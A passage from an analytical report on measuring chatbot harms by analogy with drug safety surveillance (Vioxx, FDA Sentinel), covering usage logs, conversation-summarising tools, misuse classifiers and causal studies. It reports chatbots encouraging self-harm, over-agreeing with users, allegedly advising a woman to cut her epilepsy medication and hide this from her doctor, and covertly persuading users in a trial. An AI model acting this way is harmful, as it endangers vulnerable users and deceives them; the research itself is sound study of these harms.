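The British case-crossover study gave a relative risk of 3.94 (1.88 to 8.25) after two years, more than twice its final estimate of 1.83. Moslemzadeh and colleagues warn that rising use inflates such estimates, and the way they chose patients probably made the problem worse. Everyone in the study had started Vioxx before falling ill, but the earlier comparison periods could fall before the first prescription. A patient who started the drug shortly before a heart attack would count as evidence of harm even if the drug played no part. Such patients would have been especially common in the first two years.

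Their nested case-control study avoids this bias because it compares patients and controls on the same date. It found a relative risk of 1.46 (1.18 to 1.81) after three years. The estimate after two years was almost identical, at 1.48, but was not statistically significant (0.95 to 2.32). The same estimate would have been significant with about 30 percent more patients. Denmark's case-time-control result after 18 months, which also corrects for rising use, is the best evidence that an early signal was possible.

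### What hindsight leaves out

Like the teams that pooled the trials, all of these researchers already knew which drug and illness to examine and could choose their methods accordingly. Results for other drugs are fairly encouraging. *Signal detection for recently approved products* describes a test of a related method that compares each patient's time on a drug with the same patient's time off it. The method flagged 13 of 16 known side effects of three drugs, and for one drug the signal appeared within nine months of launch. The method was less successful with harms that develop slowly, and the test also used side effects that researchers already knew about.

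Hindsight is a weaker objection for Vioxx than it seems, though, because after VIGOR's results in March 2000, anyone with access to suitable records knew to look for heart attacks. Before the withdrawal, two studies of health records, published in 2002 and 2004, found a higher heart risk on high doses. Another, published in 2003, found no increase but did not examine high doses separately.

Patadia and colleagues estimate that researchers would have waited six months to a year for access to new records. With that delay, the British case-control signal would have arrived between late 2002 and the spring of 2003, well over a year before the withdrawal but more than two years after VIGOR. The records were therefore unlikely to provide the first warning. But they could have helped settle whether Vioxx was harmful or naproxen was protective, because researchers could compare Vioxx with several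 other drugs and with no painkiller.

### The FDA's Sentinel system

After Vioxx, Congress required the FDA to build a national system for active surveillance. The agency launched the Sentinel Initiative in May 2008, tested it in a pilot called Mini-Sentinel, and opened the full system in February 2016. By April 2024 it covered 128.7 million people currently insured with participating organizations, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025). Including past members, it had 371 million patient identifiers.

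The public and private insurers in Sentinel keep their own patient records instead of sending them to a central database. They convert the records to a common data model, a shared format that represents prescriptions and diagnoses the same way for every insurer. To answer a question, Sentinel's operations center sends each insurer the same program. The insurer runs it on its own records and returns only summary results, which the center combines. This protects patients' privacy and lets competing insurers take part without handing over their files.

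Before the FDA can require a drug company to study a serious risk after approval, it must decide that side-effect reports and Sentinel would not be enough. Between 2022 and 2024, it often decided that Sentinel fell short. According to FDA minutes of a December 2025 meeting with the drug industry, most of these decisions were due to gaps in methods and the limits of insurance claims, which contain few clinical details. The agency has since linked claims to fuller medical records for more than 25 million people.

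The FDA often uses Sentinel to check suspicions that arose elsewhere. Doctors sent the agency many reports of serious bleeding on the blood thinner dabigatran, but it could not tell from them whether the number was unusual. According to The Scientist, the agency used Sentinel's pilot system to compare dabigatran with warfarin, an older blood thinner, and found no higher rate of bleeding. After a published report described an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low on a beta-blocker, the FDA used Sentinel to measure how often children took these drugs and how often their blood sugar fell dangerously low. It later added a warning to the labels.

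The FDA completed 784 Sentinel analyses between 2016 and December 2025. They contributed to 12 labeling changes, 4 public safety warnings and 1 product withdrawal, according to *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of another FDA meeting with the industry. Many other analyses showed no need for action, which is useful when a false alarm might frighten patients away from a drug they need.

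Sentinel has had less success in finding harms that nobody suspected. Since 2022 the FDA has screened eight products with TreeScan, software that checks a drug against thousands of diagnoses at once. It groups related diagnoses in a tree, so it can detect an excess of one condition or of a whole family of conditions, and it adjusts for the number of comparisons. For the diabetes and weight-loss drug semaglutide, it found nausea, vomiting and other known side effects, as well as obesity, which is a reason for taking the drug. Two alerts across the whole screening program led to formal reviews. The Sentinel Operations Center reports that the FDA closed both at the first stage.

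In March 2026 the FDA awarded Harvard Pilgrim Health Care a temporary contract worth up to $31.7 million to run Sentinel until September, with an option to extend it for another year, according to the contract tracker HigherGov (2026). The agency is planning a replacement, Sentinel 3.0, in which a data broker would arrange access to the records, according to SamSearch's summary of the notice, *Sentinel 3.0_2026 Updated Market Research* (2026). FDA employees, rather than contractors, would run the analyses.

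### Healy's objection

The psychiatrist David Healy (2025) argues in *Drug safety* that large datasets have so far not helped to resolve disputes about whether drugs are safe. He quotes a 2015 review that found no case in which Sentinel was the main source for identifying a new risk that led to major regulatory action. He also cites research that failed to detect well-established side effects in similar databases.

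Healy argues that a drug's effects vary too much between patients for simple counts to capture. An antidepressant might make one patient suicidal at the start of treatment and another only after stopping. In a third patient, another drug might hide the effect. An average across these patients could show no effect. A doctor can ask a patient when the problem began, what changed with the dose and whether the patient had ever felt that way before. Healy's main example is sexual dysfunction that persists after people stop taking certain antidepressants. Some patients describe genital numbness, which he says no psychiatric illness causes, so a careful interview can identify the drug as the cause.

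Sentinel's record since 2015 only partly addresses this. The FDA counts every labeling change to which Sentinel contributed, and the count does not show that Sentinel was the first or main source of evidence for any of them. The TreeScan results so far support Healy's doubts about finding new risks.

The stronger reply is that interviews cannot answer some of the most important questions. A doctor could have interviewed every Vioxx patient who had a heart attack without learning which of the heart attacks the drug had caused. An interview might correctly establish that dabigatran had made a particular patient bleed, but the FDA needed to know whether patients would have bled less on warfarin, which only a comparison of rates could show. Healy himself accepts that large datasets have a role in studying birth defects, cancers and cardiovascular harms that appear long after exposure.

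His objection is most convincing for harms that never enter the records. A patient who is too embarrassed to mention a sexual problem will have no diagnosis code for it, however large the database is. With AI, the records also lack the exposure. Insurers receive a claim when someone fills a prescription for a painkiller, but not when someone spends three hours a night talking to a chatbot. Researchers could find a later hospital admission for depression in Sentinel's data, but they would need the developer's records or the patient's own account to know that the patient had used a chatbot.

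## Measuring AI harms from developers' usage logs

Chatbot developers know how people used a chatbot but seldom what happened to them afterwards, whereas insurers have the opposite problem. A developer's usage log is its record of users' conversations with an AI system or actions through it.

### What the logs contain

A log can show what a person typed, what the chatbot replied, when, from which account and with which model version. Merck could not say how many people had taken Vioxx regularly, but OpenAI can count how many people use ChatGPT regularly. In October 2026 it reported that teenagers averaged under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2 percent used it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).

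Recording the model version is especially useful because developers replace their models every few months, whereas Vioxx was the same compound for five years. A developer can compare conversations from just before and just after a change to look for a sudden rise in some problem among largely the same users.

Logs still miss some exposure. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that some of Anthropic's business customers have zero-retention agreements and keep their conversations in their own cloud. Accounts also do not correspond exactly to individuals, since people share accounts and use several chatbots.

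The larger gap is that usage logs don't record what happens to the user afterwards. In October 2026 the parents of a 31-year-old engineer in Seattle sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had advised their daughter on reducing her epilepsy medication and encouraged her to hide the plan from her doctor. According to 吕 (2026), in *31岁工程师听信ChatGPT减药建议后死亡，AI风险再受拷问*, a medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy, and the level of the drug in her body was about a fifth of the therapeutic minimum. OpenAI replied that the model was an older version, and the courts have yet to decide the case. If ChatGPT gave the advice, OpenAI's logs would contain it, but they would show her death only as an end to the account's activity, which would look the same if she had switched to another chatbot.

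Logs also contain nobody who doesn't use the product, so a developer cannot get a background rate from them.

### How Clio summarizes conversations nobody reads

Conversations are too numerous for people to read and often too private. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described how Anthropic analyzes them with its own AI model, Claude. Their system works in five steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted done, leaving out private details. Ordinary software adds simple facts, such as the number of messages.
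2. A second program turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the answers into clusters.
3. The system drops any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. For the others, Claude writes a title and a summary, again without private details.
4. Claude checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.
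5. The system arranges the remaining clusters from broad topics down to narrow ones, and an analyst browses them on a map.

To test the method, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94 percent to the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Like the TreeScan software that the FDA uses on insurance claims, Clio can find patterns that nobody had thought to look for. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, abuse that is hard to recognize from any single conversation.

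Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026, after a pilot in which three outside research groups each used it to study about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) warns that a badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations.

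Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns researchers that if a question asks what went wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every one. The instructions for naming clusters also favor clear descriptions of harm, so ordinary agreement with a user can end up labeled "uncritical sycophancy". The published accuracy figures apply to topics, and Anthropic says nobody should cite them for judgments about Claude's behavior or a user's emotions. It recommends using clusters to understand what kinds of problems occur, and classifiers with fixed categories to measure how often they occur.

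Two of the privacy protections also limit the system's use for surveillance in the medical sense. The minimum cluster size can hide a harm that affects only a few people. Because each study draws a new random sample, researchers cannot follow the same users for months, as they would in a cohort study. If someone's delusions grew over forty conversations, the sample would probably include at most one of those conversations.

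### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed published study of possible harm in a developer's logs. It covers 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from December 12 to 19, 2025, and looks for those that could leave users "disempowered", meaning that they hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their own values.

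A transcript seldom shows what a user truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each of these outcomes. They called the three kinds reality distortion, value judgment distortion and action distortion, and rated each as none, mild, moderate or severe. If the AI failed to correct a wrong statistic, that counted as mild reality distortion, while confirming a user's belief in a government plot counted as severe. Severe action distortion meant the user had handed the AI many decisions in different parts of life. The researchers also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability.

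A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest for potential harm. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076 percent |
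| Severe potential for value judgment distortion, and for action distortion | Between 0.01 and 0.076 percent each |
| Severe vulnerability of the user | About 0.3 percent |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048 percent |
| Signs that a user had acted against his or her values | 0.018 percent |

At the first rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 a day with severe potential for reality distortion. The risk also varied by topic. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those on software, which made up about 40 percent of use. An average across all conversations therefore understates the risk for people who talk to Claude about their personal problems.

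With 1.5 million conversations, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate of adopted beliefs is narrow, from 0.045 to 0.052 percent. The interval doesn't account for the classifier's mistakes, which are probably a bigger source of error than chance. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 percent of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would fail it only on the severe ones.

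The researchers consider their rates of actual harm a lower bound, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. That is plausible, but false positives could make the rates too high. The study also had no comparison group. Some users who believed they were being watched would have believed it without using Claude, and the researchers cannot tell from the logs how many.

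Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A developer that waited for dissatisfied users to report this kind of harm could receive mostly positive ratings. The share of such conversations in the same feedback data rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any model, because the people who leave ratings may also have changed.

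### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025):

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15 percent | 0.05 percent |
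| Psychosis or mania | 0.07 percent | 0.01 percent |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15 percent | 0.03 percent |

The groups overlap, so the percentages cannot be added together. The two figures in the first row also use different definitions. The figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

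ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15 percent meant at least 1.2 million people a week. That figure includes everyone who expressed such thoughts to ChatGPT, whether it harmed them, helped them or made no difference. To detect harm, researchers would need a background rate for comparison, or evidence that such thoughts become more common as a person's use grows.

Later publications have not updated the estimate. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million but gave no new prevalence figures. OpenAI's October 2026 report on teenagers covers time and habits. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), OpenAI presented its break reminders as a success because nearly half of the teenagers who saw one stopped within five minutes. Nobody can tell whether the reminders worked without knowing how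 many would have stopped anyway.

### Why most flags are wrong

Developers find such users with classifiers, and when a condition is rare even a good classifier is usually wrong when it raises a flag. Suppose that 0.15 percent of a million users show explicit signs of suicidal planning. A classifier catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
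|---|---|---|
| 1,500 users with signs of planning | 1,200 | 300 |
| 998,500 users without | 9,985 | 988,515 |

The classifier flags 11,185 people, 9,985 of them (89 percent) wrongly. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.12 percent for half of the flags to be correct.

These error rates are realistic. Anthropic has Claude assess its own conversations for misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, report that self-assessment catches 78 percent of the conversations flagged by a stronger classifier, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. If only 0.15 percent of conversations involved misuse, about nine in ten of Claude's flags would be wrong too.

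A developer that simply counted flags would put the prevalence at 1.1 percent, more than seven times too high. It can correct the count if it knows the classifier's error rates. Let f be the share of users flagged, s the share of true cases caught and q the false-positive rate. The true prevalence p is then:

p = (f − q) / (s − q)

In the example, (0.011185 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) gives 0.0015, or 0.15 percent, which is the true rate. But a small error in the assumed false-positive rate has a large effect on the result. If the developer assumed a false-positive rate of 1 percent and it were really 1.05 percent, the formula would give 0.21 percent, which is more than 40 percent too high. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can change its figures considerably, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. It did not publish its classifier's error rates.

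False alarms can also create an apparent dose effect. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, someone who sends 10 messages a week has about a 1 percent chance of a false flag that week, and someone who sends 100 has a nearly 10 percent chance. Heavy users would seem more distressed than light users even if the two groups were equally well.

A second classifier could remove most of the false flags. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, it would keep 960 true cases and about 100 false ones from the 11,185 flagged users. Nine in ten of the remaining flags would be right, but the two classifiers together would miss 540 of the 1,500 people. In practice, similar models tend to make similar mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Human review is more independent but hard to scale. With 900 million users, the first classifier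 would produce about ten million flags a week, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that could not keep up with disturbing messages.

Missed cases are harder to measure than false alarms. In the example, about one in 3,300 unflagged users is a missed case, so reviewers would have to check tens of thousands of people to estimate the miss rate. Planting known cases takes less work. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, set up more than a dozen teenage accounts linked to parent accounts and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent account received an alert, according to the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*.

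According to 凤凰网, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to activate after accounts are linked, so most of the tests may have ended too early. Common Sense Media said some accounts had been linked for long enough. Either way, alerts to parents probably have a higher threshold than the classifiers behind OpenAI's statistics, so the tests are only indirect evidence that those statistics miss cases.

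### Separating wider use from worse behavior

The number of harms from a product can rise because the product has become more dangerous or only because more people use it. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figures to distinguish between these causes for chatbots that encourage or fail to discourage self-harm among US users, a harm they had also looked for in the incident databases.

They estimated how many Americans use chatbots each week by taking the 18 percent of ChatGPT's worldwide weekly users who are American and scaling that number up to cover other chatbots. For December 2025, 18 percent of 850 million is 153 million, and ChatGPT had a little over 60 percent of the market, which gives about 243 million. The figure for January 2024 was 34 million. They then assumed that 0.15 percent of users had a relevant conversation each week, and added up the weekly numbers.

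They estimated the share of poor responses from OpenAI's grades for successive versions of ChatGPT. Their estimate was about 60 percent until July 2025, when GPT-4o was the main model; 20 percent in August and September, after the release of GPT-5; and 8 percent from October, after an update.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3.0 |
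| Poor responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Poor responses per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

The rate nearly halved while the total rose by two-thirds. Someone who saw only the total would conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous, but with only the rate, they might not notice that more people were getting bad responses.

Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern of growing exposure and falling harm per exposure "mitigating". They gave it a probability of 58.6 percent, compared with 9.8 percent for "escalating", in which both grow, and 31.6 percent for "unclassifiable". These probabilities depend on margins of error that the researchers chose by rough judgment, a factor of two in either direction for poor responses and 1.5 for conversations.

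### How much depends on OpenAI's grades

Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's 0.15 percent to every week of both years and to every chatbot, so the threefold growth in relevant conversations reflects only the growth in users. The fall in the rate comes entirely from OpenAI's grades for its own models. If GPT-5 had been no better than GPT-4o, the same method would give 7.2 million poor responses in 2025 and an unchanged rate of 0.60.

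OpenAI chose difficult conversations for its tests that were likely to produce bad responses, and says the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The totals of 2.4 and 4 million are therefore probably too high. If poor responses were ten times rarer in ordinary conversations, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000. The trend would be the same only if the tests exaggerated the problem equally for every model.

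OpenAI also published a comparison that shows a smaller improvement. Clinicians who reviewed responses to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52 percent fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The shares that Mengesha and colleagues used, 60 percent and 8 percent, imply a drop of 87 percent. If the share had instead fallen by 52 percent, from 60 to 29 percent, as early as August, there would have been about 5 million poor responses in 2025. (This assumes that 45 percent of the year's conversations took place before August, roughly what steady growth implies.) The rate would still have fallen, but only to about 0.43, an improvement less than two-thirds as large as the one their shares produce.

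The clinicians agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Another study, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), used 150 conversations with each chatbot in which a simulated user expressed suicidal thoughts and then declined help. The team recorded what the chatbots did next but did not grade it, because they thought no single reply was correct.

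Outside researchers who graded responses found more failures than OpenAI's latest figures suggest. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined 69 real messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 percent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent. By Mengesha and colleagues' definition, about 44 percent of these responses were poor. But the sample is small, and the study focused on delusional conversations, where chatbots are likely to do worse than usual.

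*SAFE-Teen* (2026), by researchers at Vals AI and Stanford University, simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots and graded them against 22 safety criteria. The chatbots failed 43.3 percent of the criteria when they had no instructions about the user's age, and 24.9 percent when their instructions took account of teenagers. Changing a product's hidden instructions can thus shift its failure rate by almost as much as the improvement that Mengesha and colleagues estimated between 2024 and 2025. Different companies' chatbots have different instructions as well as different models, so it is risky to apply OpenAI's grades to all of them.

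## Testing whether an AI system caused a harm

A developer can see from its logs that a user became delusional while talking to a chatbot, but not whether the user would have become delusional anyway. To find out, researchers have to compare users with similar people who did not use the chatbot, or who used it differently. Most of the evidence so far concerns psychological harm, and little of it includes such a comparison.

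### Chatbots in psychiatric records

Case reports describe people who became manic or delusional during long exchanges with a chatbot, but they often had other problems that could explain their illness. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, drugs had brought on the psychosis, and the doctors considered the chatbot one of several factors rather than the primary cause.

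Other researchers have searched psychiatric records for similar cases. *The Parallel Consultation* calls "AI psychosis" a descriptive label, not an established diagnosis, so they have to search the notes for keywords. In Denmark, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings in the notes of nearly 54,000 patients. They found mentions in the notes of 126 patients and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them, 11 of whom had delusions. Another 32 had used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, such as learning about their illness.

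Harmful cases became more common in the Danish notes. According to NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*, Østergaard thinks part of the increase came from greater awareness among staff, but also fears that the problem is more common than most people think. The researchers did not claim to have shown cause and effect. In *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), the OECD's automated incident monitor nevertheless listed the study as a case in which chatbot use had "directly led to" worse mental health.

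*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Among 215,712 mental health patients, the search found 28 (0.013 percent) whose notes described chatbot use that had worsened their psychosis. The Danish figure for delusions alone is close, at 0.020 percent. Both figures depend on a doctor learning about the chatbot use, suspecting it of harm and writing that down, so neither is a rate of harm.

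Seventeen of the 28 Vanderbilt patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients whose chatbot use seemed harmless. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in the illness. Another possible explanation is that doctors ask more questions about what set off a first episode.

Twenty-four of the 28 cases (86 percent) entered the records after OpenAI's May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model that tended to agree with users too readily. Bergson and colleagues caution that their design cannot establish causation, and growth in chatbot use alone could explain the timing. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the number of weekly users in the United States grew about sevenfold between January 2024 and December 2025. If the growth was steady and use did not fall afterwards, at least 85 percent of all chatbot use in the study period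 came after GPT-4o's release.

### What researchers have studied

A review published in August 2026 shows how little of the research could establish a cause. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, found 119 articles on the subject:

| Subject | Articles | Main types of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harms in general | 32 | Discussion only |
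| Chatbots as mental health support | 29 | 18 tests of chatbots' replies to scripted prompts |
| Relying on chatbots for thinking | 15 | 5 correlational studies, 3 experiments |
| Emotional dependence | 36 | 19 correlational studies at one point in time, 1 over time, 1 experiment |
| AI psychosis | 7 | 6 discussions, 1 test with scripted prompts |

Tests with scripted prompts measure what a chatbot writes, not what happens to a real user, who might follow a bad reply or ignore it. In one such test, researchers ran nine chatbots through 810 simulated conversations and found that the chatbots could reinforce harmful patterns of thought, according to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* in Becker's Behavioral Health.

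The best causal evidence in the review by Diel and colleagues comes from experiments in which people who had handed mental work to a chatbot did worse on later tasks, though nobody has studied the long-term effects. The reviewers looked only for harms and did not assess the studies' quality, so their review cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

A November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, states that the FDA has not authorized any chatbot for mental health use and that experts want more high-quality studies. Millions of people already turn to general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, though these have not gone through any equivalent of the controlled trials Merck had to run before it could sell Vioxx.

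### Loneliness and reverse causation

Surveys reach far more people than case reports, but it is hard to tell from a survey whether the chatbot use or the problem came first. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that a third had used AI as a companion, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026). Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

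AI companions might make people lonely, but lonely people might also be more likely to seek out AI companions, which is called reverse causation. Suppose 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and half of the lonely ones and a quarter of the others use AI as a friend. Then 150 lonely people and 175 others use it, which is about a third of the whole group, as in Gallup's survey. Forty-six percent of the users are lonely, compared with 22 percent of the non-users, even though AI has not affected anyone's loneliness in this example.

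Surveying the same people more than once can help show whether distress or chatbot dependence comes first. Diel and colleagues describe a study that surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Those with more anxiety and depression in the first survey were more likely to depend on chatbots by the second, but those who depended on chatbots in the first were not more likely to become anxious or depressed, which suggests that distress leads to dependence. Two surveys can still miss a harm that comes and goes between them or takes longer to develop. A meta-analysis of 21 papers also found links between loneliness and chatbot use in both directions, so lonely people may turn to chatbots and then become lonelier.

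### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Random assignment rules out reverse causation only for the things that researchers assign. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers assigned participants to nine groups. Each group used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and talked about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

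Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But they chose for themselves how long to talk, so, as in a survey, something else might explain the result. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start but could not adjust for everything that happened afterwards. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to the chatbot more.

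The trial could not show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one, because all nine groups used one. Average loneliness and socializing with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could have caused these changes.

The trial could compare types of chatbot. After the researchers adjusted for time spent talking, participants who used either voice version were slightly less lonely at the end than those who used text, by 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. That adjustment is questionable because the type of chatbot affected how long people talked. They averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Someone who spent ten minutes a day with the text version was therefore more unusual, and perhaps lonelier, than someone who spent ten minutes with the expressive voice, so comparing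 the two loses some of the benefit of random assignment. Diel and colleagues summarize the trial as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

The trial was also far too small to detect serious illness. It followed 981 people for 28 days, or about 75 person-years. If one person in 1,000 had a psychiatric crisis each year, the expected number of crises in the trial would be less than 0.1. The heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

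### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A newer trial did include a comparison group that used an ordinary chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

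Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Some of that larger effect would probably fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments in which 36 to 42 percent of a conversation's effect remained after a month. At that rate, about 8 of the 21 points would be left, still much more than the 1 point from covert persuasion.

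The trial is good evidence against a large covert effect on this issue, but it could easily have missed a small one. Without adjusting for people's earlier opinions, the margin of error on the difference between any two of the three groups would be about 0.09 standard deviations if the groups were equal in size. A trial analyzed the same way would need about 13,600 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 standard deviations. An effect that small could still matter for a widely used product, since one percentage point of 100 million users is a million people.

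The result also depends on how often the policy came up. A chatbot that kept raising the subject might change more minds, although users would be more likely to notice.

### How many person-years a study needs

Researchers can measure opinions and loneliness in every participant, but hospital admissions and deaths are rare, so studying them takes many more people. Reiter's *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* describes a small trial in which doctors watched 100 patients use a medical chatbot from Google before an appointment and never had to stop a session. The true rate of sessions that doctors would have to stop could still be as high as about 3 percent.

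Suppose that a chatbot raises the rate of some serious outcome by 20 percent, from a background rate of 1 per 1,000 person-years to 1.2. By the formula used earlier for the Vioxx trials, a study with equal numbers of users and non-users needs about 945 events. The average rate across the two groups is 1.1 per 1,000 person-years, so the study needs:

945 / 0.0011 ≈ 860,000 person-years

Half of these would come from users, who would have about 515 events, and half from non-users, who would have about 430.

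If each of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users counts as continuously exposed, together they supply the 430,000 person-years of use needed in a little over four hours. It is harder to find out which users had the outcome. If one in 150 of the 128.7 million people covered by Sentinel let researchers link their insurance records to their chatbot use, and half of that group were users, one year of data would be enough.

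The calculation allows only for chance. If confounding creates a false increase, researchers with more data would only measure the false increase more precisely.

### The missing record of use

Health records rarely show whether a patient uses a chatbot. RAND, a policy research organization, surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025, and 19.2 percent said they had used chatbots for mental health advice, according to Advisory Board's *AMA sounds the alarm over youths turning to AI* (2026). Of those users, 63.3 percent had not discussed it with anyone, according to Awesome Capital's *More Youths Report Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health Advice* (2026). If even a tenth of the Danish psychiatric patients used chatbots, only about one in 43 of those users had it mentioned in their notes.

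If doctors missed users at random, the effect of a harmful chatbot would look smaller than it is. Suppose 40 percent of patients use a chatbot that raises their risk by 20 percent, and doctors record this for one user in ten. Of every 100 patients, 4 would be recorded as users, and 36 of the other 96 would also be users. The measured increase in risk would be about 12 percent.

Doctors are more likely to ask about chatbot use when a patient arrives with strange beliefs. Records of use would then be most complete for the sickest patients, so a harmless chatbot could look dangerous.

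Doctors could reduce this bias by asking every patient the same questions. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* proposes questions about how and why a patient uses AI, emotional attachment to it, beliefs and risks, and its effect on daily life. But patients may not remember how much they used a chatbot six months ago, and few would know which model they had used.

A study could get both kinds of data from volunteers who share their chat histories and medical records. Bergson and colleagues call for studies that follow patients over time and include their chat logs. In a report for the US Congress, Greene-Sanders (2026) notes that much of what is known comes from short-term studies or company disclosures, and suggests that Congress consider funding longer studies. People who agree to share private conversations may differ from those who refuse, especially if they are less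 ashamed of what they wrote.

### Learning from releases and retirements

Developers change their models on dates unrelated to any one user's health, so researchers can use those changes to avoid reverse causation.

If a developer gives a new model to randomly chosen accounts first, the release is already a randomized trial, and researchers only need to measure the outcomes. If the developer releases the model in one country before another, researchers can compare how much an outcome changes in each. Suppose psychiatric admissions rise from 50 to 56 per 100,000 people in the country with the new model, and from 50 to 52 in the country without it. The estimated effect is 4 more admissions per 100,000 people, provided that admissions would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both countries.

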